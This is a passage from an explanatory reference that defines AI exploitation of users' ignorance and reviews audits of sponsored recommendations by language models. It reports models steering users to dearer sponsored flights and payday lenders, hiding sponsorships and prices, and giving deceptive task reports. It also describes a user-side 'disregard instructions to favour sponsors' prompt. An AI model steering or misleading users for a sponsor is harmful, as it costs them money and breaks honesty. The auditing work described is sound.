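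U(π) > U(π′) while W(π) < W(π′)

Here π is how the agents behave when one of them has the privileged information, and π′ is how they would behave if it didn't. U is the informed agent's payoff, and W is the whole group's welfare.

### The supplier and the purchaser

Huang and colleagues tested this with two language-model agents that haggled over a price for up to ten rounds. The supplier was given its cost, c, and the purchaser was given the most it could pay, m. The cost and limit were $40 and $120 in one set of negotiations and $70 and $150 in the other, so the two sides always had $80 to divide. The supplier got no extra information, a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, confirmation that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, or all of that plus the purchaser's exact limit.

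The supplier's share of the $80 is I = (p − c)/(m − c), where p is the agreed price. The share was highest when the supplier knew the limit, at 0.56 in the first set (a price of about $85) and 0.68 in the second (about $124). The intermediate conditions gave erratic results. The vague hint slightly lowered the share in one set and raised it in the other, and confirmed urgency led to almost no deals in the second set. With only three negotiations per condition, some of this may be chance.

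A share of 0.56 is hard to call exploitation, since the purchaser paid $85 when it would have paid $120. People do much the same when they learn that a house has been on the market for six months and offer $10,000 less. They gain from a private fact and the seller does worse, so their offer meets the verbal definition, as does much ordinary bargaining.

The formula has the opposite problem. If W is the sum of both sides' gains, it equals $80 at any price they agree on. A supplier that used its knowledge to take $79 of the $80 would leave W unchanged, so the formula would not count this as exploitation. W falls when talks collapse, but then the supplier gains nothing either. Both inequalities hold only if the supplier raises its average profit while losing some deals.

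It is also unclear whether the comparison should take the privileged information away from the informed side or give it to the other side. In the drill case, taking it away would mean testing an assistant that has no information about the $89 drill. That assistant would also recommend the $119 drill, so the shopper would seem to have lost nothing. The loss appears only if the shopper is told about the $89 drill.

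### Five conditions

A definition for AI advisers can avoid these problems by measuring the company's gain and the user's loss against different baselines. The definition below combines the economic and legal criteria. It is this reference's own, and no court or regulator has adopted it. It won't settle every dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

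For any option x, such as a flight, let v(x) be what it is worth to the user minus its price. Let g(x) be what the developer, deployer or sponsor earns if the user takes it. The definition compares three choices:

- actual: what the user chose after the system's advice
- neutral: what the user would have chosen after advice from the same model if nobody had an interest in the outcome (the neutral baseline)
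- informed: what the user would have chosen after learning the relevant facts that the system had (the informed-choice benchmark)

Exploitation requires that an interested party gains over the neutral baseline:

G = g(actual) − g(neutral) > 0

Both terms use the real commission rates. Otherwise every commission would count as a gain, including those on sales that neutral advice would also have produced. A tester can measure G by comparing sales with and without the commercial interest, as in Qiu and Mei's measure of influence, and multiplying the difference by the commission.

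It matters that the baseline is the same model. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) compared a travel assistant's sales messages with a bare template giving the price and commission rate. Among borderline offers, one simulated traveller, a Qwen model, accepted 7.7 percentage points more with the sales messages than with the template. Even the bare template led a second simulated traveller, a Llama model, to rate the offers as a good fit, though it didn't sway the Qwen model either way. Liu concludes that supposedly neutral disclosure is not neutral. A comparison with a template also can't separate the effect of the commission from the effect of a livelier message.

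G should also be net of any business the company loses. *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett, 2026) models a shopping site that earns a commission for ranking expensive headphones first but suffers a loss when a user is dissatisfied. The site does what a price-conscious user wants if the commission is smaller than that loss. Users who never discover the cheaper option are less likely to be dissatisfied, which is one reason hiding it is profitable.

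The user, meanwhile, has to do worse than under the informed-choice benchmark:

L = v(informed) − v(actual) > 0

A tester can estimate L by giving the facts to a random half of the participants, but averages can hide losses. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, but the second kills some people who would have recovered without it. Their measure of harm therefore counts only cases in which a person would have been better off otherwise, and doesn't let other people's gains cancel them. L should work the same way, because if an assistant saves half of its users $100 and costs the other half $100, the average loss is zero even though half of the users have lost money.

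With a simulated user, a tester can replay the same conversation with a fact added and see whether the user's choice changes. No experiment can show both choices for one real person. The simulated listener in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) assumes that stated facts are very probably true and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Real people are less consistent, so simulation is better for screening models than for estimating how much money users lost.

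The company's gain must also depend on the user's ignorance. R is the part of the gain that would remain if the user knew the facts:

R = g(informed) − g(neutral) ≤ 0

The experiment that measures L also measures R if the tester records the company's income as well as the participants' choices. A few people will buy the expensive option whatever they know, so a tester might accept an R of up to half of G. This condition usually gives the same result as the loss condition, but the two can differ when a deployer earns the same commission on two flights and recommends the worse one. An informed traveller would switch to the better flight, but the deployer would earn just as much, so it gains nothing from the traveller's ignorance.

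Other definitions rely on secrecy here. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward a hidden objective. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, consider covertness a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation, because a guilt trip can work openly. The R condition doesn't count guilt trips as exploitation either. An assistant that makes a fully informed traveller feel bad about flying with a budget airline is applying pressure, which is better treated as a separate wrong.

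The loss must also be one that the user could not reasonably have avoided:

A = s − qL > 0

Here s is the cost of checking the advice, and q is the chance a reasonable user would give that checking would save them L. If A is positive, a reasonable user would have expected checking to cost more than it saved. Testers can estimate s by timing people as they check, and q by asking them beforehand how likely it is that the assistant has left out something better. Users who trust an assistant will give a low q, so a company can't encourage that trust and then blame them for not checking.

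Finally, the benefits to users must not outweigh their losses:

N = ΣL − B > 0

ΣL is the total loss to all affected users, and B is the value to users of whatever the practice pays for, such as a free service. B is the hardest quantity to measure because it depends on the company's accounts and on how much people value the improvements. An upper estimate of B is often enough, since the losses may exceed any plausible benefit.

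### A worked flight example

Suppose a traveller asks a booking assistant for a flight. One costs $600, and a comparable one on a sponsoring airline costs $1,350. The deployer earns a 10% commission on the sponsored flight only. The assistant recommends that flight without mentioning the commission or the other fare, and the traveller buys it. A neutral version of the assistant would have recommended the $600 flight, which is also what an informed traveller would have chosen. The amounts fall within the ranges that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used to test chatbots in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*

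The traveller loses $1,350 − $600 = $750, and the deployer gains 10% of $1,350, or $135. The airlines together gain the other $615, because the sponsor keeps $1,215 and its rival loses a $600 sale. If the traveller had known about the $600 fare, the deployer would have earned nothing, so R is zero.

The other two conditions need assumptions. Suppose that checking another website takes $10 worth of the traveller's time, and that reasonable travellers see a 1% chance that the assistant has left out a fare that is $750 lower. Checking then has an expected value of $7.50, so A is $2.50. Suppose also that the deployer spends the entire commission on improving its service, and that users value the improvements at $135. N is then $615.

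The table changes one feature of the case at a time.

| Case | G | L | R | A | N | Exploitation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required | above 0 | above 0 | 0 or less | above 0 | above 0 | |
| Original case | $135 | $750 | $0 | $2.50 | $615 | Yes |
| Assistant discloses the commission but not the $600 fare | $135 | $750 | $0 | −$65 | $615 | No, the traveller could have avoided the loss |
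| Traveller would pay $800 extra for the sponsoring airline | $135 | $0 | $135 | $10 | −$135 | No, the traveller lost nothing |
| Deployer earns no commission | $0 | $750 | $0 | $2.50 | $750 | No, no interested party gained |

The disclosure row assumes that travellers who read about the commission raise their estimate of q from 1% to 10%. Checking is then worth $75, and someone who still doesn't check has taken a known risk. A tester should measure that change in the estimate. If the notice is so vague that people ignore it, their estimate stays at 1% and the case still counts as exploitation. The original case only narrowly counts as exploitation, because A becomes negative once q exceeds about 1.3%. A regulator who thinks everyone should compare fares before spending $1,350 would reach a different verdict from the same data.

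A weaker preference for the airline reduces the loss without eliminating it. If the traveller would pay only $300 extra to fly with it, they would still have chosen the $600 flight, and L is $450. If they would pay $800 extra, the steering happens to leave them $50 better off than neutral advice would have. Some people would still object to the steering. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes harmful outcomes from harm in the process, and says manipulation always involves process harm because it tries to subvert a person's deliberation. The five conditions count only outcomes, so anyone who accepts the autonomy account of exploitation will find them too narrow.

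Without a commission, the traveller still loses $750, but because of bad advice. Like Qiu and Mei's measure, G can't detect a bias that the model learned in training, for instance from rewards for completed sales. A tester who suspects such a bias should add another baseline, such as the model before its sales training.

Real assistants also give different answers to the same question. Suppose this one recommends the sponsored flight 700 times in 1,000 with the commission and 400 times without it, and travellers always follow the advice. The average gain is 0.3 × $135 = $40.50. The average loss against the informed-choice benchmark is 0.7 × $750 = $525, but only 0.3 × $750 = $225 of that comes from the commission. The other $300 comes from mistakes the assistant also makes without the commission. It makes sense to report both the $525 and the $225, and to base any refund on the $225.

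A dollar figure also doesn't account for differences in travellers' wealth. In their own formula, Wu and colleagues divide the price by the user's wealth, so a $750 loss counts 20 times as much for someone with $10,000 as for someone with $200,000.

### Hard cases

The definition as it stands seems to count paid expertise as exploitation. Suppose an assistant charges $50 to find a tax deduction worth $400. Users who already knew about the deduction wouldn't pay, so the company seems to profit from the ignorance of those who do. The relevant facts therefore can't include the answer that is for sale, for the same reason that Kronman's geologist may keep quiet about the ore. They do include the fee, the likely saving and any free alternative. A user who knows those things and still pays has lost nothing. If the tax office offers a free tool that finds the same deduction and the assistant conceals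 it, L is $50. The exception has to stay narrow, or deployers will abuse it. It doesn't cover the $600 fare, because the assistant had already accepted the traveller's request to find a suitable flight.

Honest errors are easier to classify. If the assistant misreads a baggage rule and recommends the wrong flight equally often with and without a commission, G is zero. But if it makes the mistake in 5% of cases without the commission and 20% with it, the deployer gains an average of $20.25 per traveller, and the error counts even though nobody planned it. The definition leaves out intent, which *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists as one of four aspects of manipulation, alongside incentives, covertness and harm. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could attribute intent to an AI system based on its designers' aims or its foreseeable effects. Intent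 may help a court decide how severely to punish a company, but a tester doesn't need it to find out whether the steering happened. A deployer that discovers a profitable error and leaves it alone is harder to classify, because G is still zero if the error is equally common without the commission, even though the company is knowingly keeping the money.

An assistant may also withhold information for the user's safety, such as what dose of a drug is dangerous when the user seems to be in crisis. This isn't exploitation, because nobody profits. But suppose a pharmacy's assistant sells a medicine for $60 and doesn't mention an unlicensed website that sells it for $20. The pharmacy will say that it is protecting its customers. An auditor can check this against the neutral baseline. If the same model also omits the website when the pharmacy has nothing to sell, the safety explanation is credible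 and G is zero. If it mentions the website with a warning, the pharmacy's motive was probably commercial. Even then, customers who knew both the price and the risk might have chosen the $60 medicine, in which case they lost nothing.

The definition deliberately sets no minimum loss per person. A company that takes one cent from each of a million users gains $10,000, and all five conditions can hold because the effort of checking is always worth more than a cent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* argues that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that small harms to one person may add up over years. US unfairness law also allows such losses to be added together.

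A one-cent difference in spending is hard to detect in practice. If spending typically varies by $200 from one traveller to another, a randomised experiment would need more than six billion people in each group to detect that difference reliably, so an investigator would do better to read the billing code.

The last case exposes a weakness in the definition. Suppose a sponsor pays the deployer to have an assistant spend six months telling a traveller how unpleasant cheap airlines are. By the time the traveller books, they sincerely prefer the sponsoring airline by $800. L is then zero, so the most thorough steering does not count as exploitation. One remedy is to calculate v from the preferences of similar people who used a neutral assistant for the same six months. If those people are indifferent between the airlines, L is $750 again. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses shifts in people's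 beliefs to measure the effect of a manipulative chatbot, and repeated surveys could track opinions of an airline in a similar way.

Under that remedy, some welcome changes would also count as exploitation, such as when an assistant teaches someone to appreciate good coffee while selling it. Another option is to treat the shaping of the preference as one of the missing facts. The tester tells the traveller that a sponsor paid for six months of remarks about cheap airlines, and asks whether they still want the $1,350 flight. A traveller who does has arguably made the preference their own. This test is fairer to people who have learned something, but it could miss the deepest influence, because some people will defend a taste however they acquired it.

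### Choosing a benchmark when preferences are unstable

The informed-choice benchmark assumes a definite answer to what an informed user would choose, but often there isn't one, because people choose differently depending on how they learn the facts. Suppose 20% of travellers choose the $600 flight when they hear only the assistant's sales pitch. When they also get the facts, 90% choose it if the facts are in a plain list, 70% if the fares are in small print, and 55% if a picture of the sponsor's legroom appears beside them. Depending on the presentation, the missing facts changed the choices of 35 to 70 travellers in every 100, and the average loss is $262.50 to $525. A tester should try several reasonable presentations and report the range. If L is positive under all of them, the finding doesn't depend on one favourable presentation.

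Another approach is to calculate the right choice from what the user said they wanted. *Loyal Agents* (2026) does this for AI agents that face manipulative counterparts. Its gold-standard decision is the option with the highest value given the user's constraints and preferences, calculated from authorised sources only, in an unmanipulated context. This benchmark is stable and doesn't require a new group of participants for each case. But people rarely state all their preferences, and someone who asks for the cheapest flight may still refuse one that leaves at four in the morning. Calculated benchmarks are therefore most reliable when the options differ mainly in price.

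The parties may also disagree about which comparison is fair. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm as causing an outcome worse than a default, and accept that people may dispute the default. In one of their examples, a patient dies after an image-reading system misses a tumour. The family compares the system's result with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than doctors overall, so the fair comparison is with other outcomes that were possible under the policy of using it.

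The informed choice is a better default for measuring exploitation than what users would have paid without the assistant, because the assistant had the $600 fare and offered to help. A deployer could argue that travellers without an assistant typically pay $1,400, so the assistant's $1,350 recommendation saved them $50. That comparison is relevant to whether people should use the assistant at all, but using it as the default would let the deployer keep any amount of the benefit that users came for, as long as they ended up slightly better off than if they had searched alone.

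### Reasonable consumers and known individuals

Consumer law's standard of the reasonable or average consumer makes sense for an advertisement that many strangers see. But an AI assistant may know that a particular traveller has never booked a flight, is anxious about missing a wedding and tends to accept the first suggestion.

The user's loss should be measured by that user's own preferences. A reasonable consumer might save the $750, but a traveller who loves the sponsoring airline has lost nothing by flying with it. It would be strange to ignore that preference when the traveller had just explained it to the assistant.

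Avoidability needs a standard of reasonable care, since otherwise the most careless users would get the most protection. But the standard can take account of what the assistant knew. Suppose the traveller has said that they don't know how to compare fares, and that learning would take an hour worth $40. A is then $40 − $7.50 = $32.50, compared with $2.50 for an experienced traveller. A deployer whose assistant had that information can't fairly claim that the traveller should have behaved like an expert. If the assistant had no sign of the traveller's inexperience, the ordinary standard would apply.

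This rule gives companies some reason to avoid learning about their users' weaknesses, which might make their assistants less helpful but could also be good for privacy. In practice, testers would have to approximate the individual with a narrow group, for example by recruiting first-time travellers and giving the assistant the same details about each of them. The result would be an average for people like this traveller, which is as close as an experiment can get to what one person would have done.

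## Testing whether a model favours a sponsor over its user

The gain to an interested party is the easiest of the five conditions for exploitation to test on a language model, because a tester can ask the same question with and without a sponsor. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues published a test that used a simulated flight-booking assistant, and later studies mostly build on it.

### The audit step by step

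A full audit of a booking assistant would go like this:

1. Write cases that each offer two options of about equal merit, one of them much dearer. In the main flight test, these are two flights on similar schedules, one for $500–700 and the other for $1,200–1,500.
2. Put a soft sponsorship instruction in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's instructions. It names the sponsoring airlines and asks the model to prioritise them, but doesn't order the model to recommend them.
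3. Choose the sponsors at random in every trial.
4. Vary how wealthy the user seems, for example by mentioning a job or an income.
5. Score the replies. There are usually thousands, so a second language model, called the judge, does most of the scoring.
6. Run the same cases without the sponsorship instruction to get the neutral baseline, and compare the two sets of results.

The instruction has to be soft because an order would test only whether the model obeys. Testers also have to choose the sponsor at random, since models may already prefer some brands. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) studied this bias in skincare recommendations. If the same well-known airline were always the sponsor, a tester could wrongly attribute the model's existing preference for that airline to the sponsorship.

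Wu and colleagues carried out the first five steps but report no trials without a sponsor. This baseline is worth measuring because a model might take a high fare as a sign of better service, though presumably few models would recommend a flight at twice the price for no reason.

### Seven conflicts of interest

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation normally follow four maxims. They say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), give as much information as the listener needs (quantity), stay relevant (relevance), and are brief and clear (manner). An assistant with a sponsor has a motive to break each of them, and Wu and colleagues used the maxims to identify seven situations in which it might do so.

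| Situation | What favours the company | Maxims broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two products are equal, but the sponsored one is dearer | Recommending the dearer one | Relevance |
| The user asks to buy from a seller that isn't a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsor's product | Relevance, quantity |
| The model describes a sponsored product and a rival | Lying about the products or overpraising the sponsored one | Quality, manner |
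| The user might distrust a sponsored product | Leaving out the sponsorship | Quantity, manner |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Leaving out the flaw | Quantity, manner |
| The model can do a task that a sponsor charges for | Sending the user to the sponsor | Manner |
| A sponsored service would probably harm the user | Recommending it | Relevance |

Several of these resemble conduct the FTC has challenged under its deception test. In 2020, for example, it brought a complaint against LendEDU, a comparison website whose rankings looked objective but depended on payments.

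### What the models recommended

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families, running 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and apparent wealth. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro, 50% for GPT-5.1, 70% for Qwen 3 Next and 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

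Users who seemed wealthier got the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for users who seemed poorer. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for wealthier users by 17.5 points and lowered it for poorer users by 9 points, though the drop was within the margin of error.

The surgeon gets nothing for the extra $750, though one could defend this on the grounds that $750 matters less to a surgeon than to a cleaner. The effect is much like personalised pricing.

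Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another, so the overall pattern deserves more weight than any single number.

In another experiment, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored alternative every time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. No model misstated a fact about either flight, but some seemed too enthusiastic about the sponsored one. Since the sponsors were chosen at random, an honest assistant should describe the sponsored flight as the better one at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 96% of the time when it mentioned one, and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did.

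Models that mentioned a sponsored flight left out the price in 21% of cases on average. Most of the models that did this were older or weaker, though Qwen 3 Next did it 24% of the time. The models left out the sponsorship far more often, in 65% of cases, with GPT-5.1 at 89% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 98%.

A missing price is probably worse for the traveller than a missing sponsorship notice. Claude 4.5 Opus always gave the price, so the traveller could see that the sponsored flight cost more and refuse it. A traveller who doesn't see the price can't make that comparison. Leaving out the sponsorship may still count as deceptive.

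In the last experiments, Wu and colleagues told the models to promote certain sponsors when this was necessary for the user's benefit. When a user brought a maths problem to a study assistant, all the models solved it, so the user didn't need a paid study service. Grok 4.1 Fast still recommended one in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did. When the user was in financial trouble, Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the sponsored payday lenders in at most 1% of replies, but every other model tested did so at least 60% of the time.

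### Weighing the user's money against the company's

The flight results don't show whether a model favours sponsors in general or responds to the amounts at stake. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20% and the user's wealth from $400 to $200,000. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here cₛ is the sponsored fare, cₙ the other fare, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The parameter α is the model's general leaning toward the sponsor, β the weight it gives to the user's loss, and γ the weight it gives to the company's commission.

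Because the formula divides the user's loss by w, a model with a high β will recommend the sponsored flight less often to a poorer user. On a $1,350 fare, raising the commission from 1% to 20% increases the company's income from $13.50 to $270, which should strongly affect the recommendations of a model with a high γ.

Most models gave some weight to the user's loss, but their response to the commission was weak or inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had a β of 2.57 and a γ of 0.01. Grok 4.1 Fast chose the sponsor so consistently that neither weight explained much about its choices. GPT-5.1's baseline leaning fell from 0.93 without reasoning to 0.33 with it.

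Some models recommended flights that users couldn't afford. When the user could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the sponsored one 21.4% of the time on average. When the user couldn't afford either, the average rose to 31.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight to poorer-seeming users in 93% of trials.

A month later, Andreas Maier and colleagues repeated part of this analysis on GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table*. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points. Most of the wealth effect came from users with $500, who couldn't have bought the sponsored flight. Between $5,000 and $200,000, the rate rose by only about 20 points. So GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to respond to the presence of a sponsor and then to what the user can afford, but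 hardly to the size of the commission.

### Repeating the test on twelve models

Maier and colleagues also reran the main experiments on ten open-weight models, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to users who seemed wealthier.

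Those results support the claim that soft instructions steer many models, but only three of the twelve models favoured the sponsor more than half the time.

Maier and colleagues also present their baseline of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo as a close match to the original paper's 0.86. But their 0.81 is the value of α in the formula and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original 0.86 is probably already a probability, because all of that paper's baselines lie between 0 and 1. If so, the two results differ by 17 percentage points.

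The most useful part of the replication for other testers may be its account of what went wrong. Maier and colleagues first wrote their scoring program from the published description, and three faults in it produced badly wrong results without any error message:

- The program allowed the judge only 64 tokens (word fragments) per verdict. One judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program marked every reply as unclear. The sponsored rate came out at 4.7% when it should have been about 65%.
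- Some models put their answer in a field meant for reasoning. The program saved an empty reply and never scored it, which made those models seem to mention sponsors less often than they did.
- The judge could see the models' private reasoning as well as their answers. The reasoning often repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, so the judge concluded that the model had told the user about the sponsorship. The rate of hidden sponsorship came out at 3%, when the original results suggested about 96%.

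Someone who made only the last mistake would have reported that assistants are admirably open about their sponsors.

Even a working judge leaves a lot of uncertainty. Three judges scored the same 1,000 replies from the main flight test and put the sponsored rate at 47%, 65% and 71%. That range is wider than the gap between many of the models, so rankings from studies with different judges mean little. The judges agreed much less on whether a reply had hidden the sponsorship than on whether it had mentioned the sponsored flight. In Liu's test of travel-agent sales messages, one model hedged or refused in 55.9% of its messages, and another leaked internal product codes in more than 80%. A tester should set such replies aside before counting the rest as honest or steered.

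GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the ten public models did so in 958 of 1,000. A program, not a judge, identified promotions by searching the replies for lenders' names and phrases like "payday loan". This method also counts replies that mention payday loans only to warn against them. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and concluded that such errors affected fewer than 2%, but even if all 30 were classified correctly, the error rate could still be about 10%. The promotion rate would remain very high even then, and the original study found the same problem in every model except Claude 4.5 Opus.

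### What happens when the user asks for a table

Maier and colleagues then added a sentence of at most thirty tokens to the user's message. They tried four versions:

| Addition to the user's message | Public models | OpenAI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
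| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages show how often the models recommended the sponsored flight. The comparison with the table shows why paired cases are useful. In 465 of the 1,000 pairs from the public models, the model recommended the sponsored flight only without the request, and in 6 it did so only with the request. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

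The table probably explains only part of the effect, because the request also includes an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked nearly as well without a table. That instruction suits a user who mainly cares about price. A traveller who wants to weigh a better schedule against a higher fare would need a different request, which nobody has tested here.

The request to disregard sponsors is more informative about the cause because it doesn't mention price, yet it cut the rate on the public models from 46.9% to 3.7%. This suggests that the models mostly chose the more expensive flight because it was sponsored. The 3.7% rate is also the closest thing in either study to a neutral baseline. If the neutral rate is about 3.7%, sponsorship changed 43 recommendations in every 100. At fares of $600 and $1,350 and a commission of 10%, the deployer would gain an average of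 $58 per traveller, and travellers who always followed the advice would lose an average of $324.

User requests also worked better than an instruction from the deployer. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its sponsored rate from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced it to zero. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to ask for comparisons.

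That would make steering easier to avoid, since typing a sentence takes the user almost no effort. But users won't bother unless they suspect that something is wrong, and most models in these tests didn't tell them about the sponsor. A table also can't include a flight that the deployer has kept from the model. As Maier and colleagues point out, someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around, so comparison tables won't help much with payday loans.

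### The role the model is given

A model can also favour sponsors because of whom it is told it works for. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) and other studies have tested how AI shopping agents respond to products labelled "Sponsored". According to Pouryousef and colleagues, the label makes an agent less likely to choose a product. But they report that Wadi and Ma (2026) found this effect was weaker when the agent was told in its system prompt that it worked for a booking platform.

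This makes sense if the agent interprets the label according to its role. A buyer's agent would treat "Sponsored" as a reason for caution, while a platform's agent may take it as a hint about what the platform wants to sell. A deployer might therefore get the assistant to favour sponsored options somewhat just by describing it as the deployer's representative, and an auditor who searched the system prompt for the word "prioritise" would miss this. An audit should test each case with the model working for the user, for the platform, and for nobody in particular.

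A website can also steer an agent that works for the user. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, set to a low level of reasoning, shopped for a user on a simulated website. It bought the best product every time under neutral conditions, but only 63.3% of the time when the site put sponsored products near the top of the results. Moving an inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from none in 60 trials to 48. The deployer had not told the agent to favour anyone, so the steering came from the website. The result also shows that a prominent position can outweigh a warning label.

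### Models released since

Neither version of the flight test covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released later in 2026. Tests of newer models have used other designs and had more encouraging results.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Sol would slant its questions to help a sponsor. In each of 40 cases, the model asked a simulated shopper one question about two products. A separate recommender, unaware of the sponsorship, then chose a product based on the answer. With a neutral instruction, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. None of its choices changed when GPT-6 Sol was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but was also told to remain helpful.

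The rate rose to 70% when Li explicitly told the model to leave out the rival's main strength. For instance, if the sponsored headphones are more comfortable, the model might ask whether comfort or battery life matters more, but never ask about the feature on which the rival is better. The shopper answers truthfully and gets the wrong headphones. The flight tests would not detect this because their user asks for a recommendation straight away.

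Li's design included the neutral arm that the flight study lacked, but its products and preferences were artificial. Li also gave the sponsorship instruction only to the model asking the questions. GPT-6 Sol might still favour a sponsor if it had to recommend a flight itself.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps like Gmail and Amazon, under pressures that included sponsorship, and checked whether they truthfully reported what they had done. Claude Opus 5 gave no deceptive reports among the cases with a clear verdict, GPT-6 Astra gave few, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate. These results combine sponsorship with five other pressures, such as threats to replace the model. An agent can also report its actions truthfully while recommending an overpriced flight. Someone should rerun the flight test on newer models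 before anyone relies on them to resist sponsors better, though they may well do so.

### Were the models only following instructions?

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, argues that the original study simply shows models following instructions, which is good for safety. Businesses do need models that follow their instructions. A shop can tell its staff to suggest the house brand, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results also fit this explanation, since it favoured the sponsor almost regardless of the company's commission rate.

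Obedience doesn't explain all the results. Given the same soft instruction, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight 28% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, so the models were using some discretion. The models were told to promote payday lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit, so declining would have followed the instruction more faithfully. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, which is hard to explain as obedience.

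Whether an instruction is legitimate also depends on what the user has been led to expect. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that merchants who want an AI salesperson should use a separate agent with an openly commercial role and clear disclosure. A traveller who knows they are talking to an airline's sales agent will expect it to promote that airline, but a supposedly neutral adviser that does the same takes advantage of their trust. A traveller who pays $750 too much loses the same amount whether or not the model was instructed to favour the airline, though the instruction matters for deciding who is responsible.

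### From the test to real products

The flight tests show what a deployer could get from a model by adding a few lines to its system prompt, not that any deployer does this. ChatGPT's rate on a simulated booking site is also weak evidence about ChatGPT's own advertising. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, Emma Lurie and colleagues audited the real ads and found them separate from the answer, as OpenAI says they are.

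Real assistants may steer users more or less than these results suggest. A company that cares about repeat customers might tell its model to mention the cheapest fare, which would reduce the steering. A company that wanted more sales could increase it by training the model to favour sponsors, but Wu and colleagues tested only prompts. Their flights also differ mainly in price, whereas real travellers care about departure times and stopovers, so a more expensive flight is sometimes better. The tests count recommendations, so users' losses depend on how often they follow them.

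The simplest audit of a deployed assistant is for the deployer to ask it the same questions with and without the sponsorship instruction. An outside tester can ask the questions but can't remove the instruction.

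## Testing models as experts and sellers who know more than the buyer

The traveller in the flight tests could have looked up the cheaper fare, but someone who takes a rattling car to a garage can't check the mechanic's advice so easily. If the mechanic replaces the gearbox and the rattle stops, the owner still doesn't know whether tightening a bolt would have been enough, which makes the repair a credence good.

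An expert can defraud a customer in three ways:

- Undertreatment: the mechanic tightens a bolt when the gearbox is failing.
- Overtreatment: the mechanic replaces the gearbox when a bolt was loose.
- Overcharging: the mechanic tightens a bolt and bills for a gearbox.

Overcharging only moves money from the customer to the garage. Overtreatment also wastes a gearbox, and undertreatment leaves the customer with a broken car.

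### A market for repairs

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, put language models into a market that economists use to study fraud by people. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has either a serious or a minor problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth $10 to the customer. The major treatment costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, while the minor treatment costs $2 and solves only a minor one. Experts post a price for each treatment in whole dollars. Customers then either choose an expert and must accept that expert's treatment and bill, or stay home and receive $1.60. If all the experts are honest, treatment costs them $4 on average, so each visit creates $6 of value, or $24 in total if all four customers visit.

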